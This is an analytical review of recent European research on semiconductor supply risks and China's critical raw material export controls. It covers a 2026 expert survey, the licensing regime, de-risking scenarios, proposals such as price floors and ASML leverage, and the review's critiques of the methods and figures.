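In July 2026 CHIPDIPLO published *The EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey*, a new ranking of threats by Teer and Pierre Sel, an associate researcher at Institut Montaigne who specialises in China's political economy. Teer and Sel (2026) invited 237 people from the project's network to take part between 16 April and 8 May, and 55 responded (23.2 per cent). The respondents included 38 people from chip companies, research organisations and related bodies, 11 policymakers and five think-tank experts.

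The project team had reduced a list of more than 80 risks to 20 at a workshop in April 2025. It then tested the selection on eight people from industry and research organisations and presented it to European Commission officials. Respondents gave each risk two scores from zero to ten for the period up to late 2031. One was for the threat to the supply of chips, including chips in foreign products that Europe needs, such as the F-35 fighter. The other was for the threat to the competitiveness of Europe's own chip industry and research. Teer and Sel mentioned AI chips in military command systems as an example of why chip technology matters for defence as well as business.

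| Risk | Supply | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the Taiwan Strait | 8.20 | 6.05 |
| Export controls on materials | 7.96 | 7.02 |
| Export controls on chip technology and equipment | 7.47 | 7.31 |
| High energy and commodity prices in the EU | 7.24 | 7.35 |
| Export controls on chips, including legacy chips | 7.15 | 4.75 |
| Disruption of sea or air routes | 7.09 | 4.93 |
| Conflict on the Korean Peninsula | 6.49 | 4.84 |
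| Disruption of vital infrastructure | 6.38 | 5.76 |
| Lack of large-scale private capital in the EU | 6.35 | 7.96 |
| Decline of European industries that use chips | 6.35 | 7.76 |
| Shortage of skilled workers | 6.04 | 7.55 |
| Foreign controls that restrict EU technology exports | 6.02 | 6.16 |
| Forced technology transfer | 5.62 | 7.04 |
| Foreign trade barriers protecting chipmakers | 5.58 | 5.49 |
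| EU environmental and social rules, local opposition | 5.55 | 5.62 |
| Foreign trade barriers protecting industries that use chips | 5.45 | 5.27 |
| Foreign subsidies | 5.11 | 6.96 |
| Prosecution of company representatives abroad | 5.04 | 4.82 |
| Foreign local-content rules | 4.98 | 6.11 |
| Conflict between NATO and Russia | 4.89 | 3.75 |

The greatest threats to supply come from abroad, but four of the five problems that scored highest for competitiveness are within Europe. Teer and Sel concluded that subsidies, trade protection and efforts to bring production home would probably work only if Europe also became a better place to manufacture. This fits the workshop's scepticism about a Fortress. The foreign threats involve the United States as well as China, since Europe depends heavily on American chip designs and many American chipmaking tools.

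Policymakers gave export controls on materials 9.00, their highest score for any supply risk, while industry gave them 7.33. The industry group had 27 members: 21 from chip companies, four from industry associations and two from companies that use chips. Teer and Sel thought China's growing list of controls since 2023 had probably influenced the policymakers' score. The 2025 paper offers a possible reason for industry's lower score, suggesting that chipmakers may be too optimistic about raw materials because they need only small amounts. Industry may also know its stocks and suppliers better than officials do.

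With only 11 policymakers, however, a few unusual answers could account for much of the gap, and Teer and Sel published averages but no measure of how widely the answers varied. The sample was also self-selected, since everyone invited already belonged to the project's network and fewer than a quarter replied. People who worry about chip supply were probably more likely to reply. Companies that would benefit from public support or easier access to capital also had an interest in scoring those problems highly. Only two of the 55 respondents came from industries that use chips, although the 2025 paper had called for those industries to be more involved. The results are a useful record of this group's fears, but they do not represent European industry as a whole.

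The 2026 scores are also hard to interpret. Teer's 2022 survey with Bertolini scored likelihood and impact separately, in line with the HCSS practice he described to Mendelsohn. An attack on Taiwan ranked first of the ten threats for impact, but only seventh for impact multiplied by probability over five years. In 2026 respondents gave a single score meant to combine the two, so the 8.20 for Taiwan could mean that they considered a conflict likely, or merely that they considered it disastrous. Teer and Sel themselves could not tell whether a war between NATO and Russia scored low because respondents thought it unlikely or because they thought it would affect few chip factories.

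They acknowledged this as one of the survey's two limitations, and added that the instructions had not told respondents to consider both probability and impact. Asking about each separately would have more than doubled the number of questions. A combined score also made it easier to compare a possible war with a lasting problem such as high energy prices, where respondents don't need to estimate whether it will happen. It was reasonable to keep the questionnaire short for these reasons, though one more sentence in the instructions would have helped.

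The other limitation Teer and Sel named was that they left out intellectual property theft and commercial espionage, which they plan to include next time. Respondents suggested further risks, including dependence on American cloud and AI services, the unpredictability of the US administration and differences between member states' export controls. Teer and Sel did not list the sample's size or selection as a limitation, although they reported the response rate and left the smallest groups out of their comparisons.

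They recommended that governments and companies choose warning signs for each risk and check them every month, but made no proposals for dealing with the individual risks. The warning signs for Taiwan would include the modernisation of China's armed forces and the state of American ammunition stocks after the war with Iran. They also recommended regular Delphi workshops and war games, where companies could share what they know about their supply chains without putting sensitive information in writing.

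## China's export controls on raw materials

In 2022, Teer told Mendelsohn that China might use raw materials to respond to American chip restrictions. China had set a precedent in 2010 by temporarily cutting rare earth exports to Japan. Teer also expected the economic contest to affect the Netherlands, but did not say how far the controls might go.

### The controls since 2023

In *Beijing's critical raw material weapon*, Teer (2026) compared China's export controls with the American measures that preceded them. The EUISS published this long study in its Chaillot Papers series in May 2026.

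| Announced | What China controlled | Preceding American measure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Gallium and germanium | Controls on chipmaking equipment, with Dutch and Japanese support |
| 20 October 2023 | Graphite | Wider chip controls |
| 15 August 2024 | Antimony | None listed |
| 4 February 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | Extra tariff of 10 per cent |
| 4 April 2025 | Seven rare earths and some magnets made with them | "Reciprocal" tariffs |
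| 9 October 2025 | Five more rare earths, battery technology and some trade between other countries | Export restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies |

The sequence fits the forecast well, although China imposed the antimony controls without waiting for an American move. The October 2025 rules went furthest. Under them, a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain products to another foreign country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the products' value. Chinese officials did not make clear whether this would apply only to components such as magnets or also to finished goods such as cars.

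The controls require exporters to apply for a licence. China's Ministry of Commerce can approve an application quickly, leave it pending or refuse it, so it can adjust supply without announcing anything. The rules cover exports to every country. Teer thought this was probably because American companies could otherwise have bought the materials from other countries.

In April 2025 China sharply cut supplies of rare earths and magnets to almost all countries. By early September it had approved only 19 of 141 licence applications, according to a survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China. The survey also counted seven production stoppages in August and projected 46 more for September. Over the year, dysprosium and terbium, two rare earths that help magnets withstand heat, cost four times as much in Europe as in China. Teer had already reported in a 2025 policy brief for CSDS that gallium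 cost twice as much outside China as inside.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States lowered tariffs and stopped adding technology restrictions. China postponed its October rules for a year and suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The White House described this as the "de facto removal" of all the controls China had imposed since 2023. In his September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Teer pointed out that China had never announced this. The April 2025 controls and the older ones remained in force, and exports of important materials had not returned to their original levels.

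The suspensions were due to expire in November 2026. On 9 November China postponed the October rules again, until 10 January 2027, while it negotiated a wider trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). On 24 November it also extended the suspension of the ban on sales to the United States until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

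Teer had called the truce a façade, and the extensions partly support his view, because no company can plan a factory around a two-month reprieve. But China chose not to enforce its harshest rules when it had the chance, which suggests that it values the truce too.

### What China gains from the licences

In the Chaillot Paper, Teer argued that the controls had become much more than retaliation. For example, they give Beijing information, because applicants have had to submit production data, customers' names and sometimes photographs of components such as drone motors. They also give Beijing bargaining power. Before the EU–China summit of July 2025, it used the prospect of new supplies to seek the removal of EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

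Shortages interrupt production abroad and encourage companies to move it to China. A carmaker there can export a complete engine without a licence, but not the magnets that go into it. Even the few European companies whose suppliers hold "general licences" cannot easily build up stocks, since they may import no more per year than their average over the previous three years, and no more than a quarter of that in any three months. (Teer's worked example of this rule contains a slip: it limits a company that had imported 9,000 kilograms of magnets a year to 3,000.)

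Beijing also refuses licences for military use, which makes it harder for Europe, Japan and the United States to rearm. Teer added that scarcity leaves researchers with fewer materials to choose from and makes allies compete against each other for supplies. The fear of worse cuts can also deter governments from acting against China.

His evidence for these effects is strongest on the disruption of industry and the pressure on Japan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi said that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In January 2026 China banned the export of dual-use goods that could strengthen Japan's armed forces, and it supplied Japan with no gallium, germanium, terbium or dysprosium that month or the next. The evidence that researchers are losing ground is much weaker, since it relies heavily on one source in the chip industry. The evidence on arms production is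 anecdotal. The German arms maker Rheinmetall, for example, had enough rare earths for about a year. Teer argued that companies have good reasons to hide shortages, which is plausible but makes the full damage hard to check.

Teer's statement that 60 per cent of the EU Chamber's member companies expected moderate or significant disruption overstates the survey result. As he explained in a note elsewhere in the paper, the survey's percentages cover only companies that the controls had affected or that expected to be affected. These were 75 of the 131 respondents, so the share of all respondents was at most about a third. Chinese customs data, which he used for export volumes, show that average exports of 12 of 15 materials and components fell, but one expert told him that the Chinese and European figures for gallium and germanium could not be reconciled.

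### Could Europe end its dependence by 2030?

In *Starting with the end in mind* (2025), Teer and John Seaman, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, asked what it would take for the EU to need no gallium, germanium or rare earths from China by 2030. On 9 December 2024, the EUISS brought together 33 people from EU institutions, member states, industry, research organisations and think tanks. They used backcasting, which means starting from a future goal and working out the steps that would lead to it. Teer and Seaman chose 2030 because they thought China might cut off the EU by then, and acknowledged that new supply chains would take time to build.

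Participants scored ten policies from zero to ten for effectiveness and for negative consequences, once before a four-hour discussion and once after it. The published scores come from the 20 people who answered both times. Nine of the ten policies scored above five for effectiveness, but none scored as high as 9. Participants rated financial support for mines, refineries and other producers as the most effective policy, although they expected it to be expensive. They saw investment in research and training as a "no regret" measure, and thought stockpiles and faster permits would be highly effective with few drawbacks. They did not think environmental and social requirements would make supplies more secure.

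They also recommended that governments help companies start production outside China before restricting Chinese imports. Otherwise, prices would rise and China might retaliate while Europe still had no alternative. But they advised imposing the restrictions soon afterwards, because China could otherwise flood the market and bankrupt the new producers.

EUISS later presented the nine policies as recommendations to "fully de-risk" the three supply chains by 2030. The participants concluded that a combination of measures could achieve this, but their scores only weakly support that conclusion. A score above five means that a policy would probably help, which doesn't show that all nine together would reduce dependence to zero.

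In 2026 Teer sounded much more pessimistic. EUISS reported his warning that Europe was "nowhere close" to overcoming its dependence within the next decade. This does not strictly contradict the workshop's conclusion, which described what a maximal programme could achieve, while Teer was forecasting the results of existing policies. But one of his reasons, that a new mine in a developed country takes more than 20 years on average, applied just as much in 2024. Even a programme adopted immediately could hardly have opened new European mines by 2030. The goal always depended on mines in partner countries and on building refineries and magnet factories very quickly.

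In February 2026 the European Court of Auditors found that EU efforts to diversify imports had produced no "tangible results". In the Chaillot Paper, Teer expected the EU to import almost all its unprocessed rare earths until at least the mid-2030s. He cited International Energy Agency projections that existing and planned projects outside China would meet 50 per cent of non-Chinese demand for mined rare earths by 2035, 25 per cent for refining and 20 per cent for magnets. Later in the paper he gave the shortfalls as 15, 50 and 70 per cent, which do not match those projections. In both sets of figures, the shortfall is largest for magnets, of which China makes 94 per cent.

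Gallium is more promising, even though China refined nearly all of the world's supply in 2025. Industry needs only small amounts, and companies can extract it where they already process bauxite for aluminium. A Greek project has a target of 50 tonnes a year by 2028, about 5.5 per cent of world output, and an Australian one, with Japanese and American support, has a target of 100 tonnes. The 2030 goal for rare earths now looks unachievable.

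### Creating demand outside China

A subsidy to build a mine or refinery cannot keep it open if Chinese competitors push prices below its costs. The American rare earth producer Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, partly because Chinese overproduction had depressed prices. Europe produced almost 30 per cent of the world's gallium between 2000 and 2009, but its last plants, in Germany and Hungary, closed in 2013 and 2015.

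The United States and Japan have therefore started to guarantee prices. The US Department of Defense is investing $400 million in MP Materials, which bought Molycorp's old mine, and has promised it at least $110 a kilogram for two rare earths for ten years. Japanese buyers have agreed the same minimum price with the Australian company Lynas until 2038. Teer wanted the EU to join a common price floor, under which governments would compensate producers whenever the market price fell below an agreed level. He also wanted to finance new production partly from defence budgets, an idea close to those in his 2025 brief with Giuseppe Spatafora on defence spending and dual-use technology.

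In the Council on Foreign Relations report, Teer argued that grants, equity stakes and purchase agreements for particular materials are only a beginning, because they fill only specific gaps. China also dominates magnets and batteries, and increasingly some chemicals, gases and legacy semiconductors. In the Chaillot Paper, he had warned that governments would risk the "Sovietisation" of their economies if they subsidised all these industries.

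He proposed instead to make sure that non-Chinese producers had customers. Once enough supply existed, the G7 countries and their partners would impose adjustable tariffs on Chinese materials and components. They would also require European or partner content in public purchases, such as weapons and offshore wind turbines, and eventually ban Chinese materials from arms production. A European magnet maker could then sell at a price that covered its costs, and its customers rather than taxpayers would pay the difference. Countries with mineral deposits, such as Brazil and the Democratic Republic of Congo, could join if they adopted the same protections. If only one country acted, its manufacturers would pay more than their competitors elsewhere.

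Teer and Seaman reported that workshop participants had considered tariffs and "buy European" rules "moderate reward, high cost" measures, but were more favourable to common G7 security standards for public purchases. Teer later met part of this objection by including partner countries in the purchasing rules, and he kept to the participants' advice to build up supply first.

The cost to European buyers is still the main difficulty. Makers of cars, medical equipment and wind turbines would pay more for materials, while their Chinese competitors would not. Teer agreed that the European manufacturers were right to worry and also proposed tariffs on finished Chinese goods. These would protect the manufacturers' sales in Europe, but not in other countries where they compete with Chinese companies, and would raise prices for European consumers.

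Teer did not estimate how much prices would rise. He compared the $60 billion in investment that the International Energy Agency thinks is missing for a complete rare earth and magnet industry outside China with the $1.5 trillion a year that a complete cut-off would cost Europe. The $60 billion does not include the higher prices afterwards. Elsewhere in the paper he described the $1.5 trillion as production "at risk", which is not the same as a loss.

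A narrower approach might cost less. ChinaTalk's *Rare Earths*, a podcast episode with Teer and the researcher Farrell Gregory, included the case for concentrating on 25 minerals that China can use as a weapon.

### ASML and the risk of retaliation

New supplies will take years, so Teer also wanted to deter China from further cuts in the meantime. In the Council on Foreign Relations report, he called on the United States and its allies to threaten tighter limits on China's access to their markets and chip technology. In the Chaillot Paper, he recommended that the EU use its Anti-Coercion Instrument if China enforced the October 2025 rules or if its measures against Japan harmed European interests. His best example of leverage, as in his earlier plan for preventing a war over Taiwan, was ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce about 90 per cent of the world's chips.

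The United States had come close to using this leverage in 2025. According to Teer, who cited conversations with officials and people in industry, new American-led restrictions on ASML's sales to China seemed imminent between May and September. They would have covered many older machines as well as parts and servicing. Washington dropped the plan after China cut rare earth exports. Teer presented this as evidence of how well China's controls deter other governments, but it is also a strong argument against his own proposal. The United States could not sustain the threat while it needed Chinese magnets, and Europe has done less to find other suppliers.

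European leaders have not agreed to take the risk either. After a visit to China in December 2025, President Emmanuel Macron spoke of a "mutual dismantling of our aggressive policies". Teer took this to mean China's raw-material controls and the Dutch restrictions on ASML, so Macron was apparently willing to trade away the leverage Teer wanted to use. China Observers' *How China uses critical materials to divide the transatlantic alliance* adds that the more dependent European economies may resist measures that could provoke further Chinese restrictions. EUISS reported that audience members at the launch of the Chaillot Paper asked how Europe should manage the risk of escalation.

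Teer argued that allies should act together. Japan dominates the production of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that chipmakers need, and the United States leads in chip design. Together with the EU, the two countries also dominate most other chipmaking equipment. He also pointed to January 2026, when Trump withdrew a tariff threat over Greenland after the EU threatened to retaliate against €93 billion of trade. But Teer thought China could bear far more economic pain than the United States, so the episode is weak evidence of how Beijing would react.

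He accepted that retaliation carried risks, but thought that continued Chinese pressure and the loss of European industry would be worse. The threat would be most credible as a response to a complete cut-off, when Europe would have little left to lose. It is less convincing as a way to make China lift the current controls, because China could respond by stopping the supplies that still arrive.

### Chinese criticism and European confidence

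Chinese commentators object to treating dependence on China as a danger. *EU's reported China trade risk task force reflects Brussels' strategic anxiety* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, describes a new European Commission task force that would prepare for a trade conflict and look for other sources of rare earths. Chinese analysts complained that the EU increasingly saw trade as a risk rather than an opportunity, and warned that this could damage trust and make supply chains less certain. Xu Yanzhuo of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made a similar criticism of American minerals policy and predicted that the country with the most open supply chain would win in the end, although China itself withholds export licences.

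The academic article *Demystifying China's critical minerals strategies* raises a more serious objection by attributing China's minerals policies mainly to domestic problems and priorities. It also warns that a confrontational strategy could itself cause disruption. Some of Teer's own evidence fits this view. China merged dozens of rare earth companies over the decades and tried to clean up a very polluting industry. Teer also cited Xi's call in 2020 to make foreign production more dependent on China, but Xi presented this as a way to deter foreigners from cutting off China's supplies. However, domestic priorities do not explain the measures against Japan, which followed a statement about Taiwan.

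Steven Everts, the director of the EUISS, is more confident than Teer about Europe's position. In the EUISS's *Europeans don't need to be afraid of China* (2026), he argued that Europe is in a stronger position than Europeans think and has every reason to be assertive. Teer also wanted an assertive policy, but mainly because he thought Europe's position was deteriorating.

The evidence that Europe has leverage over China is mixed. In the Chaillot Paper, Teer cited one careful set of case studies that found no clear-cut European chokepoint apart from ASML. A statistical study found 43 "critical" Chinese dependencies on the EU, but it used data from 2021 to 2023 and defined "critical" loosely. Access to the European market may matter more. Teer based this point on a study by Alicia García-Herrero and Tim Rühlig, with whom he had written about transatlantic standards in 2025.

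Teer believed Europe probably had more leverage than these studies found, because researchers rarely saw companies' detailed supply-chain data. He therefore proposed a Geoeconomic Office of Net Assessment within the European Commission, with temporary staff from industry, to map Europe's dependencies on China and China's on Europe. It would begin with the more than 800 items on China's dual-use export list.
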